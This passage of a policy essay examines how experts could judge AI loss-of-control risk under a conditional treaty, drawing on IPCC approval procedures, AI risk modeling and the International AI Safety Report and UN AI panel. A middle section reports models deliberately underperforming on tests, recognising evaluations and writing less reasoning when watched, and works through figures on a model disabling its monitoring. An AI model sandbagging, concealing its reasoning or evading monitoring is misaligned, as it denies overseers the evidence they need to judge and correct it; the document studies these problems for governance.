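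Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists understand a process poorly and should say so. In the next three, they know whether a quantity will rise or fall, then its order of magnitude, then its range. In the highest two, they can give a probability, or a probability distribution over all possible values. As Betz reads the guidance, authors who cannot agree on a range should give an order of magnitude instead. He does not claim that the IPCC's reports always follow this advice.

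Others doubt that it removes the problem. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims and that the criticism applies to its work even after some repairs to Betz's argument. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that in practice they must put their results into a form that policymakers can use. For instance, an expert's vague views about loss of control may fit two of the IPCC's categories equally well, and the choice between them could alter how alarmed a minister is.

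Betz's answer to the regress is only partly convincing, because hedging a finding to make it more certain also makes it less informative. The statement that a loss of control is possible is very secure, but it is compatible with a risk of 0.01 per cent and a risk of 20 per cent, so Government A cannot compare it with a threshold of 2 per cent. This is tolerable under an advisory design, where ministers receive the hedged report and decide how cautious to be, as Betz thinks they should.

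Under a delegated design, hedged reports are not enough, because somebody must declare whether the risk has crossed the threshold. That declaration is a plain hypothesis of the kind Rudner had in mind. Governments can narrow the experts' discretion by writing a rule for doubt into the treaty. If the experts put the risk at 1 to 5 per cent and the threshold is 2 per cent, a rule that uses the top of the range starts the halt and a rule that uses the bottom does not. The governments would then have made the largest value judgement themselves, though the experts would still decide where the range begins and ends.

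### What "unacceptable risk" contains

The physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the term "trans-science" for questions of fact that one can ask of science but that science cannot answer. The probability of a loss of control within two years looks like such a question, because nobody can run the next two years a thousand times and count how often control is lost.

*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal *Minerva*, suggested distinguishing questions that are inherently beyond the methods of science from those that are only beyond its present knowledge. Loss of control involves both. Better tests might show whether a particular model disables its monitoring when given evidence that nobody is watching. Experiments may never be able to show how companies, armies and several AI systems would behave together in an unprecedented crisis. Governments can fund research on the model's behaviour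 and wait for results, but for the crisis they will have to rely on judgement, even if a panel expresses that judgement as a percentage.

In the worked example's terms, whether a risk is "unacceptable" under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on the probability p, the loss L, the cost C and a rule for what to do when the estimate straddles the threshold. Testing gives the AI safety institutes some authority on p, and economists could help estimate parts of C. But the institutes have no special standing to decide how much future generations count, who should bear the cost of a halt or which kind of mistake is worse. Two institutes could therefore agree on every test result, and even on p, and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

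Governments would take back most of these judgements if they wrote a numerical risk threshold and a rule for handling uncertainty into the treaty. The institutes would then have to estimate risk precisely enough to compare it with the threshold. Governments might also want to raise the threshold once a model came near it.

### What assessors can report in 2026

There is no agreed method for producing such an estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and covers AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and part of the risk of loss of control. It points out that tests show whether a model has a capability, but not how likely or how large a resulting harm would be. A model that can write malware does damage only if someone uses it, or it acts by itself, against a target whose defences fail.

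Most existing thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. Developers' safety frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon. The concern is clear, but two careful assessors could apply the phrase to the same model and disagree. California's law SB 53 is more exact about harm. Jackson and colleagues describe its catastrophic risks as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Roughly speaking, the law sets a number for L, the size of the harm, but describes p, its probability, only with the word "plausibly".

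Some researchers are trying to supply the missing number. One method breaks a scenario into steps, uses experts' judgment to turn test scores into a probability for each step, and combines the probabilities by simulation. Its developers have applied it to cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues earlier proposed a network of conditional probabilities that links capabilities, defences and other causes. They intend its output to trigger an audit or a pause in deployment when the risk crosses a set level, which is close to what a delegated design would require. However, the standard version of such a network cannot represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders constantly reacting to each other.

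The results can also change drastically with the assumptions. Most current risk models treat their uncertain quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose a path to loss of control has five steps, and the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). If a single underlying ability determines success at every step, the chance is 50 per cent. Government B would continue on the lower figure and halt on the higher one, and a panel might have little evidence for choosing between the two figures.

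Insurers can check a flood-risk model against records of past floods. The catastrophes that concern AI assessors have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented, so a model of AI risk could be badly wrong for years before anyone noticed. Many of today's models may also give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only a few of the ways things could go wrong. Assessors have no shared catalogue of loss-of-control scenarios like the one security specialists use for cyberattacks. A lower bound can justify a halt if it already exceeds the threshold, but it cannot justify continuing.

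Jackson and colleagues suggest running several imperfect models side by side and noting where they disagree. They add that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher figures may be enough for deciding which safeguards to build first. This is sensible, but it makes the right estimate depend on its use, as Rudner and Douglas would expect. "Conservative" is also ambiguous. To someone worried about loss of control, it means assuming the worst about the AI model, while a finance minister might take it to mean not stopping an industry on thin evidence.

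Where data are missing, assessors turn to expert judgement. Few people know both the domain and the AI systems well enough, so researchers have begun using language models to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues see some promise in this but warn that it is circular, since the estimates would come from the same kind of system being assessed. The problem is especially serious for loss of control, because the danger includes systems that mislead their overseers.

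The tests have become harder to interpret. When the British institute warned in 2024 that tests could not certify a system as safe, a poor score still seemed informative. Scholefield and colleagues report Luca Righetti's view that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. But Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says researchers have since caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when a good result would have prevented their release. A low score may now mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it.

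By Rodriguez's account, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released this year, could tell about half the time when it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it, which weakened the other main way of checking a model. She says the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, which is different from finding it dangerous, and the company released it anyway. Rodriguez argues for slowing AI development, and her account is short and written for a general audience, so the details deserve some caution.

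Test results are weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 independent chances to disable its monitoring and it never does. They can then be 95 per cent confident that it would do so in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such cases (3 divided by the number of trials). At 99 per cent confidence the limit rises to about 0.46 per cent, and choosing between the two levels is again the kind of value judgement Rudner described. If the model recognised half the trials as tests, only the other 500 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the limit at 95 per cent confidence doubles to 0.6 per cent. This assumes that the model recognises tests at random. If it recognised exactly the most dangerous scenarios, the testers would have almost no evidence about them. None of these figures is the probability of a loss of control, which also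 depends on what happens after the monitoring is disabled.

Some findings remain fairly firm. Rodriguez notes that whether a model can discover unknown security flaws in widely used software is a yes-or-no question. For Astra the answer was yes, and a panel could report that with confidence. It could also report how often the model misbehaved in tests, how often it seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and how far experts' estimates of the overall danger diverged. An estimate of the overall risk of losing control would probably belong near the bottom of the IPCC's scale, where scientists may have an order of magnitude at best. The British institute's November letter to the prime minister is a finding of this sort.

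## Government approval of IPCC summaries, line by line

The IPCC's authors choose how to express their uncertainty, but member governments must approve the summary for policymakers, which is the part most politicians read. Before the IPCC publishes a summary, government delegates go through the draft with the authors and agree on every sentence. The IPCC has used this procedure for more than thirty years, and governments could treat a finding about AI risk in the same way.

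An IPCC summary informs policy but does not put any policy into effect. A sentence about how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming to 1.5°C does not oblige any government to cut them. Governments negotiate their obligations elsewhere, mainly under the United Nations climate convention. They already control the political decision, and line-by-line approval also gives them a say in the scientific findings.

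### From the outline to the final draft

An assessment usually takes five to seven years. Three working groups report on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it (mitigation). A synthesis report then combines their findings.

Governments decide whether to commission a report and approve its outline, down to the chapter titles and bullet points. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that some governments have objected even at this stage to terms such as "fossil fuel". The authors then write on their own. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments comment once more on the final draft of the summary.

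A working group's co-chairs, the scientists who lead it, put together a team to write the summary, usually with two authors from each chapter. The team has to reduce more than 1,000 pages to about 30, according to Hughes (2024) in *The Politics of Approval*. After the last government comments arrive, the team has roughly two weeks to redraft. The authors also learn from the comments which phrases will cause trouble. De Pryck thinks this can lead to self-censorship, although some authors leave a contested statement in and defend it. If an author drops a sentence before governments see it, comparing drafts later will not reveal the loss.

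The IPCC's factsheet *How does the IPCC approve reports?* distinguishes three kinds of endorsement.

| Endorsement | Document | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summary for policymakers | Agree the text line by line, in consultation with the authors |
| Adoption | The longer synthesis report | Discuss and agree the text section by section |
| Acceptance | Full report of a working group | Agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without negotiating the wording |

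Once a working group has approved its summary, the IPCC as a whole cannot change it. Authors may then edit the full report only to make minor corrections or to make it consistent with the summary. Negotiations over the summary can therefore have some influence on the scientific report it is based on.

### Inside an approval session

Delegations sit in alphabetical order, facing a screen that shows the sentence under discussion. A co-chair sits on the podium with the scientists who wrote the passage. One of the scientists explains the evidence, delegates ask for the floor, and the co-chair presses them to propose concrete wording. In-person sessions are scheduled to last about five days, and the online sessions held during the pandemic took two weeks.

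If a few delegations remain unhappy, the chair may send them to a "huddle" with the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. Larger disputes go to a contact group, which can meet for several days. Two delegates chair it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The full session must then agree to the group's wording, and a delegation that missed the contact group can reopen the argument.

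In 1990, when the IPCC finished its first assessment, lobbyists for the oil and coal industries and for environmental groups could also suggest wording. During the second assessment, completed in 1995, a co-chair asked them to leave the floor to governments. Observers can still speak, but governments decide the wording. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), which follows one session almost sentence by sentence, records a Quaker organisation proposing an ending for the summary's last sentence.

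The authors can refuse a change that conflicts with the full report. At the same session, Iran wanted to mention natural causes of warming, and an author objected that these contributed minimally. When Ecuador questioned the label "high confidence" on one sentence, the chair reminded delegates that the authors were responsible for such labels. However, the authors cannot keep a true sentence in the summary by themselves.

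IPCC authors have some informal leverage over governments. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates suddenly became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day. De Pryck, who retells the episode, observes that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. Delegates do not always accept this authority. In 1995 Mohammad Al Sabban, who led the Saudi delegation, told the climate scientist Ben Santer that an author's job was to serve the world's governments and not to have an independent opinion.

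Governments can approve a sentence by consensus even if some of them dislike it. The rules governments agreed in 1991 call for "best endeavours" to reach consensus and allow a dissenting government to have its view recorded. In practice, a sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak. A government that still objects can ask for a footnote, but few want to be named in one. In 1995, Al Sabban's delegation withdrew an objection when its country would have been the only one named in the footnote.

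The usual alternative is to delete the passage. A determined government can keep objecting until time runs short, and the others may then drop a paragraph to save the rest. Every government formally has this power, but using it takes staff. Hughes counts 177 countries that attended at least one of five synthesis approvals between 1990 and 2023, and 104 of them typically sent a single delegate, who cannot sit in two contact groups at once. In the three working-group sessions of 2021 and 2022, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions.

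### How much the text changes

The most detailed comparison of drafts and final texts is *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). It covers the eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments, completed in 2007 and 2014, and compares the draft that governments received for their last review with the text they approved. All eight summaries grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. The average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth. Some summaries became easier to read and others harder, depending on the measure.

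Mach and colleagues examined why the text changed in one summary, the 2014 summary on impacts. Of the 886 changes they found, the authors had made 598 before the session, mostly in response to written comments, and 288 came during it. The researchers assigned each change up to two purposes. Clarity and scientific rigour made up 38 per cent of the purposes before the session and 23 per cent during it. Policy relevance rose from 6 to 15 per cent, and comprehensiveness, which often meant adding examples, rose from 8 to 15 per cent.

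Politically sensitive passages mostly grew as well, with some large exceptions.

| Passage | Words in draft | Words in final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature rise (physical science, 2013) | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Cumulative emissions (physical science, 2013) | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts (impacts, 2014) | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Box on the climate convention's objective (impacts, 2014) | 445 | 593 | +33% |
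| International cooperation (mitigation, 2014) | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on the climate convention's objective (synthesis, 2014) | 156 | 0 | Deleted |

Mach and colleagues conclude that approval generally makes the summaries more relevant and influential, but concede that deletions may distort the content when consensus fails on a large scale. The outcome also seems to depend on the session, since governments approved one of the two boxes on the convention's objective and deleted the other in the same year.

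The passage on cumulative emissions shows that contested material can survive government approval. It supported the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on the total carbon dioxide the world can emit for a given amount of warming. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the references to cumulative emissions, and the budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. *Changing climate change* recounts that the supporting chapter's authors had heard rumours of resistance and prepared the chapter for it sentence by sentence.

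The study's findings about the purposes of the changes should be treated with some caution. Chris Field, one of its four authors, had co-chaired the working group that produced the summary they examined, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. The team therefore knew the reasons for many changes better than any outsider could, but was also judging its own work. None of the study's eleven categories of purpose covers national interest, so if a delegate asked for more balance to protect an oil industry, the change would probably count as balance.

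Word counts cannot settle the matter either, because qualifications also make a text longer. During the approval of the 2022 mitigation summary, Saudi Arabia intervened seven times to add the word "unabated" to passages on cutting emissions. The word limits those passages to emissions that are not captured, which leaves room for burning fossil fuels with carbon capture. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted the extra length to blunt its message. Gabriel Chan, who worked on the 2014 mitigation report, told Inside Climate News that the study by Mach and colleagues did not compare the final summaries with the full reports. That comparison would test dilution more directly.

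### Authors and their home governments

Governments can also gain influence through the authors. Governments nominate candidates, and the IPCC's elected leadership chose 721 experts from 2,858 nominees for the sixth assessment. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examines whether authors are more receptive to comments from the country where they work.

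Crippa and Bayer collected all 4,954 written comments that governments made on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. Some were simple, such as India's request to delete the word "potential", which the summary's authors granted. Research assistants recorded whether the authors had changed the text in response to each comment and whether they had deleted anything. Crippa and Bayer then traced each passage to the chapters behind it to identify the authors responsible for handling the comment. They analysed 3,646 comments after removing editorial ones, those from the European Union as a body, and those that made several points or concerned several passages.

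The authors took up 31 per cent of the comments, and 8 per cent led to a deletion. Countries with many authors did better, with rates of 37 and 12 per cent for the United States and 37 and 10 per cent for Germany. But the link across countries was fairly weak (a correlation of 0.27), and chance could plausibly explain it. Belgium and St Lucia did well with few or no authors. Countries with many scientists might also simply write better comments. However, Crippa and Bayer analysed individual comments and found that authors were more likely to accept one from a government whose country employed more of the author team.

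They attribute this favouritism to career incentives. Two thirds of the IPCC authors they surveyed said the reports affect national research strategies and funding, so an academic may gain from a text that favours the home government's priorities. Direct orders seem a less likely explanation, because authors who worked for governments did not show the same favouritism.

An experiment within the same survey of 225 authors did not support the theory. Crippa and Bayer randomly varied the nationality of the government behind a comment, and this made no difference to whether authors accepted the comment. They suggest that authors show favouritism only when they can disguise it. In practice, authors decide in teams and can justify a choice by pointing to the full report, whereas in the experiment they decided alone. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The study also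 covers only written comments submitted before the session, so it cannot show whether authors favour their own governments during the session itself.

### The 2014 mitigation summary

In April 2014, delegates met to approve the mitigation summary of the IPCC's fifth assessment while their governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol had required developed countries to take the lead in cutting emissions. Many developed countries wanted to revisit the division between developed and developing countries, while some developing countries with growing economies and emissions wanted to keep it. The draft summary grouped countries by income, which did not match that division.

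One government called it biased to assign developed countries much of the causal responsibility for climate change, because developing countries had produced 48 per cent of cumulative emissions between 1850 and 2010. China, on the other side, complained that the draft concentrated on 2000 to 2010 and neglected both the longer history and emissions per person. All of these figures could be correct, but which countries looked responsible depended partly on the period chosen and whether emissions were divided by population.

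A contact group met over three days and failed to agree. Accounts differ on what governments then removed. Mach and colleagues count three figures, with ten panels, that showed emissions by region or income group. Hughes, who relies on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report of the session, counts four figures and all the related paragraphs. They may have compared different versions, since Mach and colleagues started from the draft that governments had reviewed months earlier. The summary also lost its references to the relevant parts of the full report. Opponents of the income groups had said openly that they feared policymakers would use the summary in the negotiations.

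The cuts to the section on international cooperation came after scientists and delegates failed to reach a compromise in a final night of talks. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped write the section, protested publicly. He later complained in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that journalists had turned his criticism of one section into an attack on the whole process. He told Inside Climate News that some people in the discussions were also negotiating the climate agreement, and that asking them to validate text on the same subjects quickly "may just have been an impossible task".

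Other authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. The information was still public, but governments had refused to endorse it, so negotiators could not cite it as something they had all approved.

### Interlaken, March 2023

The approval of the sixth assessment's synthesis report in Interlaken, Switzerland, is a better example of delay than of deleted text. The session opened on Monday 13 March and was due to close on Friday. It ended on Sunday evening, 49 hours late, after delegates worked around the clock from Friday. The IPCC's secretary said that approval sessions always run over.

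Much of the draft came, often word for word, from reports that governments had already approved, but delegates still argued about which parts to include. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete a short reference to carbon dioxide and methane from a sentence about the causes of warming. A huddle moved the details to a footnote that gave each gas's exact contribution. India and others also wanted the summary to state that 58 per cent of historical carbon dioxide emissions came before 1990, while the United States, Australia and New Zealand stressed the 42 per cent that came after. The authors confirmed that both figures were correct, and the summary included both. These compromises made the text longer but no less accurate.

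The delay also narrowed the consensus to countries whose delegates could stay. By Saturday night most delegates from developing countries had left because they could not change their travel plans. On Sunday Brazil's delegate announced that he had to go too, which left nobody from South America. No African delegates remained either. Those still present informally agreed to avoid changing the text unless they had to. When China asked why a word had changed, an author replied that the authors were "as depleted as delegates" and could not remember.

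The last hours also showed that governments can be overruled. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted to remove a figure on investment from the longer synthesis report because governments had declined to approve it for the 2022 mitigation summary. The chair cut off the debate, the page passed with the figure, and the United States had its opposition recorded. But this happened during adoption, which is less strict than line-by-line approval.

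In the current cycle, the IPCC's seventh, governments have argued about when the reports should be finished. Some want the three working-group reports in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others want more time to examine drafts before approving them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that the IPCC again failed to agree on a timetable in 2025, deferring the question to its next session and authorising only enough work to continue through 2026. Delegates were not very optimistic about reaching agreement. Both sides said they wanted to include developing countries better. That concern is reasonable after Interlaken, but a dispute over the calendar can also keep findings from negotiators when they need them.

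### Ownership and dilution

The main defence of the procedure is that governments cannot easily disown what they have approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that the governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Field and his fellow co-chair Vicente Barros called this shared ownership a key reason for the reports' influence. De Pryck agrees that government approval is one of the main reasons policymakers regard the IPCC as legitimate. The UN's biodiversity panel and environment programme have adopted similar procedures. Campaigners also use the approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

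But approval has not stopped governments from distancing themselves from a report. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States had a statement added to the meeting's record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that followed, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report. Their approval had committed them to less than Pachauri claimed. It still made openly attacking the science more awkward, and the dispute was over the word "welcome".

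The delegates who sat through the approval session may also be the only people who feel ownership of the summary. The British government has been among the most active in the IPCC, yet *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* found that British members of parliament underestimate how urgently global emissions need to peak.

The evidence for dilution is strongest where a finding affects what a country may have to do. The 2014 deletions are one example. Another, which is disputed, is from 2007, when a lead author reportedly walked out after Chinese and Saudi objections had lowered the stated certainty of a finding. John Houghton, who had co-chaired the physical science group, said that year that nobody had changed any wording for political or ideological reasons. His claim is hard to reconcile with the record of 2014, when governments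 gave their negotiating position as the reason for a deletion.

De Pryck, who attended sessions from 2014 to 2022, thinks most government comments make the summary clearer and some give abstract statements a needed "reality check". There is no version of the IPCC without government approval to compare against, so nobody can measure how much influence its reports would lose if the authors had the final word. But the evidence indicates that governments mostly lengthen and adjust the text, and remove findings mainly when those findings could strengthen another country's claims against them.

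### Governments approving a finding about AI risk

A finding under a conditional treaty would always be of that dangerous kind. If all forty countries in the example had to approve the panel's estimate of 3 per cent, and did, the benefit could be considerable. A minister who had approved the number in March could hardly claim in April that the scientists had made it up, and the debate would move to whether a halt was worthwhile. Governments that doubted the tests would also have had the chance to question the testers directly before committing themselves.

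Any of the forty governments could refuse, however. A climate summary that loses a paragraph still has thirty pages left, but a finding about AI risk may be a single sentence that gives a number and states that it exceeds the threshold. If governments delete that sentence, there is no finding. Under a delegated design, a government that could block the sentence could block the halt, so the decision would not really be delegated. Under an advisory design, ministers can ignore a finding but have to do so in public. Line-by-line approval would let a government avoid explaining its inaction by blocking the finding first.

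Governments might also weaken the sentence until it was too vague to compare with the threshold. An IPCC author can resist such changes by citing the published literature. But an AI finding might depend on test results that a company or a single national institute keeps confidential, so a sceptical delegation could say that it could not check them.

The delays would also matter more for AI, because developers move so quickly. Even without the years of drafting, the IPCC's last steps take weeks. In Interlaken, the summary could contain only what earlier reports supported, which kept newer findings out. Under the same rule, an AI panel would have to exclude any model that appeared after it had finished its report, and that might be the model that worried it most.

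The imbalance between delegations would probably be larger than in the IPCC. The United States and China would have the strongest reasons to object and the technical staff to do it well, while a smaller country exposed to the same loss of control might send one delegate. If the pattern Crippa and Bayer found holds for AI, American and Chinese experts might also be more receptive to their own governments' comments.

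Treaty drafters could keep some of the ownership without letting any one government block the text. They could set a deadline after which the authors' wording stands and objections appear in footnotes under the objectors' names. The Saudi retreat of 1995 suggests governments would rather avoid such footnotes. Drafters could also move government approval to the beginning, as the IPCC does with its outlines. Governments would then agree line by line on what the panel must estimate, which tests count and what each term means, and the experts would write the finding without them. Governments would still fight over the wording, as they do over IPCC outlines, but they would not yet know whose models would cross the threshold.

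## Expert control of the text: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Experts already decide the final text of the International AI Safety Report, which surveys research on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. A government's nominee who disagrees with the text can ask for a footnote. The report began at an international summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Britain, the host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report. The IPCC inspired it, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. But governments do not approve the text of the report or that of the UN's newer scientific panel on AI.

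### How the Safety Report is made

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules, which date from February 2024. The chair has ultimate responsibility for each edition. He decides its scope, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on the content, including the wording. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit may nominate a member, and the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) now nominate members too. The members meet at least twice per edition, with the chair presiding, and comment on drafts. A secretariat recruits the writers, subject to the chair's decision, collects the members' comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

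Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the review of the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to the government nominees, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

If nominees disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if they cannot find one, the chair decides. Nominees then see a near-final version and can have any remaining objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. Unlike an IPCC delegation, a nominee cannot get a sentence deleted just by refusing to agree to it.

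The rules also exclude policy recommendations. The writers can report that tests miss dangerous capabilities, but they cannot call for a halt, and they probably cannot declare a risk unacceptable.

### Text, appointments, and money and staff

A scientific body can be independent in its text, its appointments, or its funding and staff, and it may have one kind of independence without the others. A government that cannot edit a report may still be able to choose a cautious chair or withdraw the staff.

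The Safety Report is most independent in who controls its text. The experts who wrote the 2026 edition, led by Bengio, "jointly had full discretion" over its content. A disclaimer separates the text from the views of the supporting governments and even from Bengio's own. British and Indian ministers contributed forewords, which readers can easily tell apart from the assessment.

The *International AI Safety Report* is only partly independent in its appointments. Bengio chooses the writers, but Britain appointed him as chair, and the published rules don't say how long the chair serves or how he would be replaced. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) announced that he would stay on for that year. Governments choose their own nominees to the advisory panel, and the nominees' backgrounds vary widely. The UK government's July 2025 membership list includes professors from Brazil and India,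 Sony's chief technology officer for Japan, and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce.

The report is least independent in its funding and staffing. Britain agreed in 2025 to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term international home for it, and was still providing it a year later. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. This doesn't prove that Britain shaped the findings, but the secretariat staff help find the writers and handle every comment from other governments. If a British government lost interest, Bengio could keep full authority over the report but lose the staff who help him produce it.

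### From the interim version to the 2026 edition

Official descriptions of the governments' role have become more modest with each edition. In February 2024 the UK government promised that the countries behind the Bletchley summit's declaration would "all have a hand in" writing the report. The interim version followed in May. Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues' *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* puts the number of contributing experts at 75, and the UK government said the advisory panel had overseen the work. The 2026 edition states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy.

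The rules gave the chair the final word from the start, so the newer wording probably just describes the same arrangement more accurately. It also protects the nominees, because an official can comment on a chapter about loss of control without committing her ministry to its claims.

The International AI Safety Report has been written much faster than IPCC reports. The interim version came out six months after the summit, and the first full edition, with contributions from about 100 experts, came out in January 2025. Two short updates followed because the technology had moved on, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. It is narrower than the first, covering only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work.

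Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that pre-release tests have become less reliable. Most of the secretariat comes from an institute that tests models, so this admission is at least some evidence that the staff do not remove unwelcome findings.

### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

Governments nominated the members of the advisory panel that backs the International AI Safety Report, but they did not endorse its findings. The report's publicity describes it as backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the official press release carried by PR Newswire, attributes this backing to the panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counts nominees from the UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 nations, including Britain, China, France, Germany, India and Japan.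 Liming Zhu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, later filled the country's seat, which had been vacant in July 2025, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

The United States is missing from the list. It had mandated the first edition with China, France and others, and its Commerce Department lawyer was still on the panel in July 2025. Bengio confirmed in February that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether it disliked the content or was avoiding international commitments in general. Its refusal could not block the text, but it left the country where most of the leading developers are based without even a nominal connection to the findings.

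### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum with no regulatory power where all member states can discuss policy. The panel presents an annual report to the dialogue and can also publish thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and its mandate excludes military AI.

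Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Countries widely agreed on protecting the panel from technology companies. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that left them out. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write its procedures, whereas an assembly of member states decides the IPCC's.

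More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the forty seats. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly voted to appoint everyone on it for three years. No country may have more than two members. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows that the United States, China and Germany each have two. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Bengio also leads the Safety Report and sits on the EU's scientific panel on AI, so when these bodies agree, governments are partly hearing from the same person.

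The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about six weeks of writing. The report covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, security and human rights. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

At the launch, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Bengio defended the lack of recommendations. He argued that truth and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth, as in the political wrangling over IPCC summaries. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the panel to keep a "clean separation" between science and policy. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions can be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

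The experts had to negotiate even without governments present. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and said that the most contested findings had required the most evidence and negotiation. Forty experts can therefore weaken a finding even when no diplomats are involved. They probably argue from evidence more often than a delegate protecting an oil industry does. But a minister who wants to know how bad things could get will learn much more about where the experts agree than about how far their views differ.

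### Whether the UN panel is independent

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the panel was asking the public to trust its members simply because they were scientists. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. However, the critics found no amounts or conditions for the donations, and no declarations of individual members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture.

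Some members do have possible conflicts of interest, though. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists employees of Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Publishing declarations of interest would not be difficult. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of such declarations, and the European Commission publishes them for the sixty experts on the scientific panel that advises it on the EU's AI Act.

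The panel's secretariat raises a similar problem. Oweke reports that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to do the secretariat's work, but the UN says this office coordinates it, with staff from two other UN agencies. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office and the panel's scientific work, because the office also has a policy mandate. They also propose pooling donations so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular report.

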